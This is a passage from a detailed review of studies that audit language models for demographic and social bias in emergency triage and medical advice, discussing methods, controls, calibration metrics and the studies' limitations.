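OLMo never identified a user writing in the dialect as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, with ratios from 0.92 to 1.08 across the tasks. A model can therefore give speakers of a dialect different advice without inferring their race. However, the "White" version was the question in standard English, so the gaps include any effect of rewriting the question.

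The health questions came from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), which placed 8,011 real conversations before each question. Llama 3 70B answered just under half of the medical questions differently for Black and White users, and overall it told Black users to seek care more often. That share would probably be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers had picked the ones on which each model was least certain. With so many conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The groups may also have been discussing different topics. Tonneau and colleagues reduced such differences in topic in one of their two datasets by comparing conversations that started from the same opening prompt.

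### Names and the format of the question

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested how language models respond to names in hiring, lending and medical triage. The study paired each of 12 invented cases per field with 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked it against three others.

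An earlier benchmark on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran specified their main test for this reversal before collecting data and did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

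In this audit, the order of the list had an effect comparable to that of the names. Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the data could not establish that order mattered more. Young and Matthews describe the audit as showing that the choice between rating and ranking mattered about as much as the names, but the audit's own paper does not report that.

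The triage results are strong evidence against a gap in ratings but weak evidence against a gap in rankings. Ratings for patients with Black and White names differed by 0.003 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.021. For rankings, the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.23 places. Because there were only 12 triage cases, both results provide little evidence about other kinds of patients.

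To test whether their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran also planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings. The method estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. Few audits include a check like this, and it makes a null result much easier to interpret.

When the four cases in a ranking differed only in name, hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them all equal every time. In a later session, the models described 89% of the name-only rankings as tests of fairness, compared with 2% of rankings in which the cases also differed in quality. These results make a ranking of identical cases nearly useless as a test, but they don't show that the models were hiding a preference, because the instructions allowed ties and a tie is the right answer for identical cases.

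The result for names may not apply to dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that comparing speakers directly makes dialect bias larger.

### How patients write

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed how patients' messages looked and sounded while trying to keep the medical content the same. They used 61 synthetic cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. Some edits imitated people who are anxious, dramatic, unused to computers or not fluent in English. In one message about a rash, the uncertain version adds "I think" and "maybe", and the colourful version opens with "Oh god".

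GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, each answered every message three times. Llama 3 8B then extracted three decisions from each answer: whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a resource such as a test. The table covers the decision about managing at home. Each figure is in percentage points above the rate for rerunning the original message.

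| Edit | Advice changed | Changed toward self-care | Wrongly changed toward self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender markers removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
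| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the cases for which clinicians had supplied an answer, so it can exceed the one before it.

Every edit made the advice less stable, but the direction of the changes is less clear than the study's emphasis on reduced care suggests. If the first two columns both count all cases, as the definitions imply, typing errors moved about one point of advice toward self-care and six points away from it. Colourful language moved advice about equally in both directions, and only lower-case text moved it almost entirely toward self-care. Overall accuracy on these messages did not fall, and Gourabathina and colleagues say they are demonstrating brittleness, not a reliable effect of any one edit.

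The results by gender are more worrying. After most edits, the models wrongly advised women against visiting a clinician more often than they did men. Advice about managing at home was often less stable for men, but women were more likely to receive it when they needed care. With extra spaces in the message, the models made about 7% more errors for women. When the researchers removed all signs of gender and asked each model to infer it, they found similar gaps between patients the model classified as women and those it classified as men.

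However, the men and women in this comparison had different illnesses and wrote different messages, so they were not counterfactual pairs, and some of the gap may come from those differences. The models are also old now. Llama 3 8B both wrote the changes in tone and read the answers, though the researchers checked its work by hand.

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in full, in three voices. The first was clinical. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient described the illness through money and work troubles, and in the cultural voice, through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. On average, they made 26% more errors in the two patient voices than in the clinical one.

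In one case, the clinical version says that a patient with dementia has no hallucinations. In the cultural version, the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease from the clinical version, but with the cultural version, eight of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. The models apparently responded to the mention of phantoms and missed that the patient denied seeing them.

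The retellings were more than twice as long as the clinical versions, often left out the exact age, and usually added some relevant detail. Singh and colleagues checked each of these differences, and none explained most of the accuracy gap. Missing information is an unlikely cause, because accuracy was still 6.8 points lower in 84 socioeconomic retellings where the generator had accidentally attached the whole original case at the end. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the patient's voice, since the added story could have distracted the models.

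Telling the models to ignore the patient's voice removed only 14% of the gap. The gap fell from 9.8 points to 4.7 when the same model first rewrote the account as a clinical case, then answered from the rewrite alone. This also raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. The rewrites sometimes included invented details, so a clinic would need to check them.

### How clinicians describe patients

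A patient's record can also contain earlier clinicians' opinions. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three types of stigmatising language. The first is doubt about what the patient reports, as when a clinician writes that he "is insisting" his pain is still a 10. The second is blame, such as treating a missed dose as the patient's fault. The third is maligning the patient through demeaning descriptions or stereotypes.

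Clinical experts wrote one neutral case for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers then replaced up to 21 phrases in each case and varied the patient's name, age, gender and, except in the sickle cell case, race. The models chose among four treatment plans for each case. The least responsive plan scored 0, the two intermediate plans each scored 50, and the most comprehensive scored 100. For sickle cell pain, the choices ranged from a non-opioid painkiller to a high dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid.

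All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. Even one such sentence produced a significant shift, and the average effect grew as the researchers added more. Expressions of doubt lowered the treatment scores most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, perhaps because it has no objective test that could outweigh a sceptical note, and smallest for sickle cell disease.

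This steady growth is good evidence that the wording matters. The significance of the one-sentence result is less secure, because each condition had only one underlying case, and its 128 demographic versions were not independent patients. The study also had no harmless rewording to compare with the stigmatising one, so part of the one-sentence effect could come simply from changing a sentence.

Some of the replacements changed the facts as well as the tone. In one neutral note, discomfort limited a movement test, while in the stigmatising version the patient made a "poor effort". Another pair replaces "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" with a statement that the patient frequently overuses it. A careful doctor who believed the stigmatising version might also prescribe differently. The model's response could therefore be a reasonable reading of an unfair note, but the patient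 would still receive worse care.

Huang and colleagues report that stigmatising language had far larger effects than the patient's demographics, and conclude that the main risk is shifting from open prejudice to this subtler kind. They may be right, but the comparison is uneven because it sets as many as 21 altered phrases against a single name or label.

The researchers tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Letting the model reason for longer reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and helped less when the note contained many stigmatising phrases. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, although a similar step halved the gap in Singh and colleagues' study. One likely reason for the difference is that a patient's story still contains the facts, whereas a note that records "poor effort" omits the patient's discomfort, and a rewrite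 can't restore it.

### Circumstances that stand in for a group

A plain fact can be an indirect cue if it is more common in one group than another. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 such proxies on 220 real emergency visits. For each proxy, GPT-4o mini assigned an ESI level to the original case, a version with a favourable sentence added, and a version with an unfavourable one added. The levels for the favourable and unfavourable versions differed significantly for about three-quarters of the proxies.

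Zhang treats these differences as hidden bias because he considers nothing in the sentences relevant to urgency. He removed some medical details from the sentences before testing, but several that remain would matter to a triage nurse.

| Clinical information | Unfavourable details in the test | Why they might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Left hospital within the past two weeks | The visit could be for a complication |
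| Clear | Fears a partner after recent conflict | The patient may have hidden injuries or be in danger |
| Clear | Smokes daily and sometimes uses drugs | These affect the likely causes of symptoms such as chest pain |
| Clear | Works night shifts and is often tired | Fatigue is a symptom |
| Possible | Put off care because of cost, or had a long journey | The illness may be more advanced |
| Possible | Has trouble understanding instructions | This could be new confusion, which calls for level 2 |
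| Possible | Lives near industry with poor air | This could matter for a patient with asthma |
| None about this patient | Lives in an area with low incomes, high crime or few grocery stores | |
| None about this patient | Arrived when buses weren't running or the department was crowded | |

A shift after a detail in the last two rows is much better evidence of a problem than a shift after a recent discharge. The favourable versions need the same scrutiny. In one, the patient reached the hospital within ten minutes of the first symptoms, which a nurse would want to know in a possible stroke.

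For some proxies, the favourable and unfavourable sentences moved the level in the same direction. Zhang concludes that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. It could equally have reacted to the presence of an extra sentence, and the study had no neutral sentence to rule this out.

Zhang's most useful finding is that GPT-4o mini gave higher urgency ratings to patients who had arrived by ambulance. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to arrive that way than Black patients of similar urgency. Together, these patterns could move White patients up the queue even if the model ignored race. Swapping the race in a note would not reveal this, just as it would not have revealed the bias in the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Zhang showed the two patterns separately and did not measure the resulting gap between White and Black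 patients.

### Choosing cues and controls

**Audits should use several names per group** because a name suggests more than race. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two names. The models' choices depended more on the names' gender, age and popularity than on race, and varied with the sentence. If the Black name in an audit also sounds older than the White name, the auditor can't tell whether race or age affected the response.

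Suppose that individual names within a group vary in their effect with a standard deviation of τ, and that the auditor uses *m* names for each of two groups. The choice of names alone then adds a standard error of

$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

to the estimated gap. If τ is 0.1 points on a pain scale, this is 0.14 points with one name per group, 0.10 with two and 0.045 with ten. Running more cases with the same names doesn't reduce it. The problem varies by task, and individual names made almost no difference in the hiring ratings of Vohra and Ravikiran.

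Asking people what the names suggest to them also helps. For *AgentFairBench* (2026), the benchmark that supplied Vohra and Ravikiran's cases, ten volunteers rated 30 names. They recognised the intended groups but also confirmed some unintended differences. One of these was smaller than tests with a panel of language models had indicated, so models are not a safe substitute for human raters.

Audits should use more than one kind of cue. Tonneau and colleagues recommend choosing cues that real users produce and reporting the results for each cue separately. An average could hide a dialect gap if several other cues have no effect. The right mix depends on the tool. A chatbot for patients needs tests of dialect, spelling and earlier conversation, while a tool that summarises records needs tests of names and clinicians' wording.

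An audit should include a **control edit**, which changes the text in a similar way but carries no social meaning. For the man with flank pain, the control for "He has been sleeping in his car" could be "He has been listening to the radio in his car". If both sentences lower the model's urgency rating equally, his housing isn't the reason. The auditor should compare the two edited versions directly, since both add a sentence about a car, and compare the control with the original to see what an extra sentence does by itself.

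| Cue | What else it can change | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Apparent age, social class and familiarity | Another name from the same group |
| Dialect | Grammar and reading level | A paraphrase in standard English |
| Earlier conversation | Topic, tone and length | Another person from the same group discussing the same topic |
| Message style | Emphasis and apparent certainty about symptoms | A plain rewording of similar length |
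| Wording in the record | The facts that the note reports | A neutral rewording of the same sentence |
| Added circumstance | Medical risk and length | An irrelevant sentence of similar length |

Experiments that translate prompts need a control for translation errors. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes a model whose triage advice changed with the language of the prompt. The study used back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, to help separate the effect of the language from translation errors.

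**Every group should get the same cases.** Vohra and Ravikiran didn't do this in a side test of different instructions. With one reworded instruction, job applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on the five-point scale and those with White names averaged 3.43, but the Black names had by chance been put on weaker applications. When they compared the names on the same applications, the gap almost disappeared.

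## Tests against real patient records and outcomes

If a model moves the man with flank pain from level 3 to level 2 when the note mentions that he sleeps in his car, the model is sensitive to housing. An auditor can't tell from this change alone which level was better. If a scan later finds that the stone has blocked an infected kidney, which is an emergency, then level 2 was better and the added sentence improved the decision by accident.

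Hospital records often show what happened to a patient later, such as whether they went home, went to intensive care or died. An auditor who edits a social detail in real cases can therefore check whether it made the model's decisions worse. Such tests are still rare. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage published up to the end of 2025. The equity findings were projected from assumptions rather than observed in patients.

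### Pairs in which one patient got worse

Jarrett and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. Using emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, they paired patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later deteriorated. Three open models then chose which patient needed care first. When the records contained no demographic, social or stigmatising information, all three models identified the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institution, UT Southwestern.

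The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate and asked the model again, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department moved the model's choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The typical effects were smaller, but the frequent-visitor detail did some harm in every model and dataset. Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

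That null result also serves as a control. Mentioning insurance lengthens the summary much as mentioning past visits does, so the extra text alone is unlikely to explain the harm from the frequent-visitor label. The null result doesn't show that race never matters, because a detail could do harm in one model and none in another, and so have no consistent effect across models.

Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral and stigmatising wording. The stigmatising version did more harm in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the two versions did not always state the same facts, a problem that also affected the notes in Huang and colleagues' study. In one pair, the neutral version was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and the stigmatising version was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin that day has a higher risk of overdose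 and serious infection than one in stable treatment. If a model gives the patient who injected heroin *lower* priority, it has made a clinical mistake as well as responding to the tone.

The design is also limited because it added the detail only to the patient who later deteriorated, so anything that lowered that patient's priority counted as harm. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with the same vital signs, a model that used this fact could choose correctly more often across the whole department and still do badly on this test. An auditor could check for this by adding the same detail to the other patient in each pair instead and counting how many choices improve. Even if the improvements offset the harms, seriously ill frequent visitors would still be given lower priority, and triage exists largely to catch such patients.

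The models also compared only two people at a time. In a full waiting room, a patient who loses one comparison might wait no longer or several hours longer, depending on who else is waiting. The experiment did not involve a live system, and the results varied a lot by model. In Alexander's report, Jarrett advises hospitals to test each tool against real patient outcomes before using it.

### Under-triage and calibration by group

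An auditor who has a whole set of records can also compare error rates between groups. Let *L* be the level that the model gives and *R* the reference level, usually the one that the triage nurse recorded. Since level 5 is the least urgent, the model under-triages a patient when *L* is greater than *R*. The under-triage rate for a group *g*, and the gap between women and men, are

$$\text{UT}_g = P(L > R \mid g) \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{UT}} = \text{UT}_{\text{women}} - \text{UT}_{\text{men}}$$

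The calibration gap replaces the nurse's judgment with an outcome, such as admission to hospital. It is the largest difference between the groups' admission rates at any one level *k*:

$$\text{Cal}_{\text{gap}} = \max_k \left| P(\text{admitted} \mid L = k, \text{women}) - P(\text{admitted} \mid L = k, \text{men}) \right|$$

In a hypothetical example, a tool rates 1,000 women and 1,000 men with the same mix of illnesses. In each group, 440 patients belong at level 2 and the rest at level 3. The tool never rates a patient as more urgent than they are.

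| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the tool puts at level 2 | 360 | 400 |
| Patients it under-triages | 80 (8%) | 40 (4%) |
| Admissions among those at level 2 | 220 of 360 (61.1%) | 240 of 400 (60.0%) |
| Admissions among those at level 3 | 260 of 640 (40.6%) | 240 of 600 (40.0%) |

The tool under-triages twice as many women as men, but the calibration gap is only 1.1 percentage points. The 40 extra women at level 3 barely change the average because they are a small part of a group of 640, and half of them are admitted, which is close to the normal 40% at that level.

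The size of the under-triage gap depends on the denominator. Here the gap is 4 percentage points across all patients, but 9 points (18% versus 9%) among those who should have been triaged to level 2. An audit should state which denominator it uses, since both are in use.

### Gender swaps in five models

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) applied paired and group metrics to the same models. They built 9,368 short cases from emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess, using the recorded age, sex, complaint, vital signs and medicines. The records contain no names, so the researchers invented a first name to match each patient's sex and race. For 9,346 cases, they also made a copy with the other gender and a new name. Five models rated every case and copy at a temperature of zero under four prompts, for 374,275 evaluations in total.

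Every column of the table except the fourth gives results for the ordinary prompt. The second and third columns are calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

| Model | Level changed after gender swap | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Level changed with name, age and gender removed | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 2.5 |
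| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% | 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 2.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% | 2.0 |

DeepSeek's roughly 1,120 flips disadvantaged women 2.15 times as often as men, and chance can't plausibly explain a split that uneven across so many flips. The gap was widest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 flips and the man less urgent in 10. Bias is especially dangerous there because a delayed diagnosis of a heart attack can be fatal.

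DeepSeek showed the clearest lean against women, yet it also tied for the smallest calibration gap, 0.013. Among the patients it placed at level 2, for example, hospitals had admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men. A hospital that checked only calibration would have missed the lean.

Young and Matthews relate this to the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, though they note that the underlying theorem does not cover paired tests. A simpler explanation, suggested by the worked example, is that a net lean of 4.4 points moves too few patients to change the admission rate much at any level. The gap may also be small partly because of the study design. Young and Matthews linked each case to the outcome of the visit it came from. If the calibration sample includes the gender-swapped copies, every patient counts once as a woman and once as a man with the same outcome. Whenever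 the model gives both versions the same level, they add the same outcome to the women's and men's admission rates at that level. A calibration check should therefore use only the original patients.

### The 5% threshold

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute a flip rate below 5% to chance and to treat a rate above 15% as systematic bias. All five models exceeded 5%, and Young and Matthews concluded that all five respond to gender more than chance would explain. Their data support this conclusion for only some of the models.

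The study measured an instability floor for only one model, Gemini. Across two runs of the same 500 cases, the level changed in 2 of the 499 valid pairs, or 0.4%. A 5% threshold is therefore far too lenient for Gemini, since a flip rate of 3% would pass despite being several times the floor.

The prompt without demographics gives a baseline flip rate for the other prompts. It removes the name, age and gender and makes the pronouns neutral, so the two twins should become the same text. Any flips between them would then be variation between runs of one prompt. This baseline was 11.9% for DeepSeek, 13.5% for Mistral and 63.5% for Nemotron, all at a temperature of zero. Their flip rates after the gender swap were about the same or lower. The baselines are approximate, because removing a patient's age may leave the model less certain than it would be with the full case.

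The fixed thresholds therefore rank the models badly. Only Nemotron exceeds the 15% threshold for systematic bias, but it is mostly unstable and leans only slightly against men. DeepSeek falls in the middle band, although its flips are the most one-sided. The signed disparity separates the two models, at 4.4 points against women for DeepSeek and 1.8 points against men for Nemotron.

On this reading, the reported benefits of hiding demographics from a model were also guaranteed, because two identical prompts cannot produce a lean except by chance. Young and Matthews report that hiding demographics cut Gemini's flip rate by 96% and removed DeepSeek's lean. The effect on agreement with the nurses' levels is more informative. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, agreement fell only from 0.598 to 0.584 for Gemini but from 0.436 to 0.208 for Nemotron.

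A related experiment changed the name and the word "female" one at a time to find out which mattered more. For DeepSeek, changing the gender word alone produced a lean of 1.57 to 1 against women, while changing the name within the same gender produced almost none. For Gemini, either change alone flipped more answers (about 19%) than both together (11.7%), which the researchers attribute to an interaction between name and gender. But the Gemini comparison has a problem similar to the one above, because the single changes were run through a different hosting service from the original cases. Switching hosts had altered another model's opioid doses in the researchers' pain audit, and it could account for the extra flips here.

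The same study also ran its pairs with and without an instruction to ignore demographics, which is part of an experiment that earlier audits lacked. The instruction reduced Gemini's lean from 1.34 to 1.10 and left DeepSeek's almost unchanged at 2.12. It also raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered agreement with the nurses for all five, and Gemini then put 93% of patients at level 1. These results cover only one wording of each instruction, but they are a good reason to test a fairness prompt before adding it to a triage tool.

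All five models also rarely used level 1, the level for patients who need resuscitation. Nurses had given that level to 16.8% of the patients in the sample, and Gemini gave it to 1.6%. Comparing women with men would not reveal this error, which could leave patients who need resuscitation waiting.

### Using a model to audit nurses

*A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to study bias in people rather than in language models. It tests whether triage nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital treated men and women differently. Nobody can show a nurse the same patient twice with a different sex, so the researchers trained a model, Mistral NeMo 12B, to predict the triage level a nurse would record. After excluding children, sex-specific conditions and level 1 emergencies, they had 144,888 admissions from 2016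 to 2021, and they trained the model on half of them. A second model rewrote the records in the other half to change the patient's sex. If the trained model imitates the nurses well, its prediction for a rewritten record is an estimate of the level they would have recorded.

The predicted level changed in 8.4% of the pairs, in both directions. The female version got a less urgent level 1.1 percentage points more often than the male version. An earlier version of the analysis put this difference at 2.1%, the figure Young and Matthews cite. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 76,432 admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess, the same difference was about 2.2 points.

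The effect appeared mainly in the decisions of female nurses and was close to zero for male nurses, who handled far fewer of the patients. The researchers offer no firm explanation for this difference. The team's first paper, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), also found that the effect grew when patients reported more pain and shrank as nurses gained experience.

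To check whether the bias came from the model's general training, Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a smaller model from scratch only on the Bordeaux records. It showed a similar bias on one of their two measures and a weaker one on the other, so most of the effect probably comes from the hospital's own decisions.

They also retrained the main model on the Boston records after removing every sign of the patient's sex. The average gap between the model's ratings of men and women fell from 0.033 of a level to almost nothing, and its agreement with the nurses did not fall. Unlike in the test with identical twins, a gap could have remained here because men and women came in with different illnesses, which still showed in the clinical details.

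The effect is small, and its meaning for patients is uncertain. A 1.1-point effect across all emergency visits in France would mean about 110,000 extra lower-urgency ratings for women each year, but the researchers warn against giving that projection much weight. They trained the main model only once, and it may exaggerate the nurses' own patterns. The method could also miss some bias. If a nurse describes a woman's chest pain more vaguely than a man's, changing "she" to "he" leaves the vague description in place.

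### What the records cannot settle

A nurse's level is a quick judgment made with limited information, and there is no accepted standard for what the level should have been. If nurses had rated 10% of women one level too low, a model that rated everyone correctly would appear to over-triage those women. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that model agreement depended heavily on the reference used. With plain prompting, agreement was 0.92 with the answers in the official ESI handbook, 0.60 with levels that Korean experts had agreed on afterwards, and 0.56 with the levels that Boston nurses recorded on arrival. Some of the difference arises because the handbook's cases are more complete, but the nurses' levels are also the least reliable of the three.

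Direct evidence shows that recorded triage levels differ by group. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) found that men were more likely than women to receive an urgent level, even after adjustment for vital signs and diagnoses. The bias can also pass into other tools. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) describes a model for predicting admission that gave the triage score more weight for Black children than for White children.

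Hospital admission is a decision by staff as well as an outcome, so it can reflect their bias. Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?* (2025) reports that hospital staff were less likely to admit Black and Hispanic patients than White patients with the same triage level. Suppose half of the patients in each group need a bed, and the hospital admits all of the White patients who need one but only four in five of the Black patients who do. A tool that accurately predicts admission will then rate Black patients as less urgent, and it will look well calibrated because its lower ratings match the admission records. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same fault in an algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. Deaths and transfers to intensive care depend less on one clinician's discretion, but they are rarer, so an audit that uses them needs more records.

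Treatment changes outcomes too. Of two patients with the same serious infection, one might get antibiotics within an hour and go home after two days, while the other waits four hours and ends up in intensive care. Only the second has a recorded deterioration, so a test built on such pairs would mark a model wrong for prioritizing the first patient, though both needed urgent care. If one group of patients has usually waited longer, its members will deteriorate more often for that reason alone. Statistical adjustment can help if the records include who received which treatment and when, but they seldom include the reasons.

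Young and Matthews had to exclude 6,155 visits in which the patient left before seeing a clinician. Hospital records usually don't show what happens to such patients next, and those who give up after a long wait may include the very people whose urgency triage underestimated.

One remedy is to ask clinicians to judge the cases again without knowing the patient's sex. Guerra-Adames and colleagues recommend this as their next step, with separate results for complaints such as chest pain and breathlessness, where a delay matters most. It would cost far more than running a model, but it would provide a reference that doesn't depend on the original nurse's rating or the treatment that followed. The clinicians would still be relying on notes written by someone who had seen the patient.

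The evidence also comes from very few places. Beth Israel Deaconess has released data on about 425,000 emergency visits to researchers. EQUITRIAGE uses these records, as do Zhang's study of proxy details and the bias tests by Lee and colleagues. The hospital also supplied one of the two sets of records used by Jarrett and colleagues, and the American records used by Guerra-Adames and colleagues. Agreement among these studies may therefore partly reflect how staff at one Boston teaching hospital triaged patients and wrote notes.

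## What written answers, stated reasons and model internals reveal

Auditors can compare triage levels or opioid offers directly, but discharge letters, care plans and replies to patients often contain no single decision to compare. A model could prescribe the same drug to the man with flank pain whether or not he sleeps in his car, yet explain his kidney stone fully in one letter and lecture him about painkillers in the other. To detect such differences, auditors can have people or software read the text, ask the model to explain its answer, or examine the model's internal calculations.

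### Ratings by people

In 2024, Pfohl and colleagues set out much of the method for rating written answers. Their collection, EquityMedQA, contains 4,619 items, each a question or pair of questions likely to provoke biased answers. One of its seven sets covers health disparities in the United States, and another covers tropical diseases. A language model wrote 3,758 of the items, and raters generally found less bias in answers to those than in answers to questions that people wrote.

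The raters looked for six kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy for some groups | An answer claims that young people are not at risk of joint disease |
| Missing experiences | An answer about incontinence covers only women who have given birth |
| Stereotyping | An answer describes a patient with a stock phrase about their group |
| Missing structural causes | An answer reports that a group's cancers are found late but not that the group has poorer access to testing |
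| Accepting a biased premise | An answer repeats a derogatory stereotype from the question |
| Withholding help | An answer about malaria gives one group less information than another |

Raters used three rubrics, or scoring guides. The first was for assessing a single answer, and the second was for comparing two answers to the same question, usually from different models. With the third, the counterfactual rubric, raters compared the answers to two questions that differed only in the patient's identity or another detail of context. They also judged whether the *ideal* answers would differ, which let them separate warranted responses to the changed detail from unwarranted ones.

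Physicians, health equity specialists and members of the public gave 17,099 ratings, mostly of answers from Med-PaLM 2, an older Google medical model. The equity specialists found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions and 3.0% of answers to ordinary health searches. The EquityMedQA questions therefore provoke bias, but the rate they produce doesn't show how often patients would encounter it. On one mixed set of questions, members of the public reported more bias than either professional group, and younger people reported more than older people.

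Raters within each group also disagreed, though the size of the disagreement depends on the statistic. For a yes-or-no judgment, two common measures are

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 0.5}{0.5} \qquad\qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Randolph's kappa, κ, compares $P_o$, the share of answers on which raters agree, with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Krippendorff's alpha, α, compares $D_o$, the share on which they disagree, with $D_e$, the share expected if all their ratings were shuffled at random. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 answers as biased, with only 4 in common. They agree on 88 answers, so kappa is 0.76, but alpha is only 0.34 because they mostly disagree about which answers are biased. Pfohl and colleagues found this pattern, with modest kappa and poor alpha.

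Raters can also miss known errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false claim that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists flagged it. Most raters accepted answers that recommended the old equations for estimating kidney function, which include a race multiplier. Raters would probably have caught both errors if they had been given a list of specific false claims to look for.

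Human raters can detect stereotypes and omissions that a count of treatment decisions would miss because the treatment is unchanged. But a broad question such as "Is this answer biased?" produces unreliable ratings. Later studies of written advice have asked narrower questions or automated the reading.

### Counting what the text contains

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, combined counts of specific content with expert ratings. They asked GPT-4 for a nursing care plan for a single case, in which a cardiac patient insults a nurse who has failed to find a vein. They created 96 patient profiles by varying sex, age, income, education and urban or rural home, and ran each one 100 times. Two researchers read all 9,600 plans and recorded which of eight themes each contained.

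Nearly every plan covered communication and emotional support, but how often other themes appeared depended on the patient's profile. Plans for older patients were 62% more likely to include family support and 33% more likely to include pain management. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings, which appeared in 68% of all plans. More family support may be reasonable for older patients, but it is harder to justify suggesting changes such as a calmer room less often for poorer patients.

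A theme count doesn't distinguish a passing mention from a detailed plan, so two senior cardiac nurses also scored 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. Plans for urban patients scored 0.22 points higher for completeness and 0.14 higher for applicability than plans for rural patients, but 0.09 lower for safety. The nurses agreed well, with weighted kappas of 0.76 to 0.81, probably in part because they had a detailed manual and had practised together. They also came from the same hospital department, so they may have overlooked the same things.

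The larger weakness is that all 9,600 plans concern the same incident, so they are poor evidence of how GPT-4 would plan care for anyone else.

Software can measure some features of text without raters. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, applied readability formulas based on word and sentence length to 42,000 advice messages from Llama 3 8B. Advice for intersex patients scored about two school grades harder to read than advice for men or women. In every medical category, American Indian and Alaska Native patients received the least readable advice.

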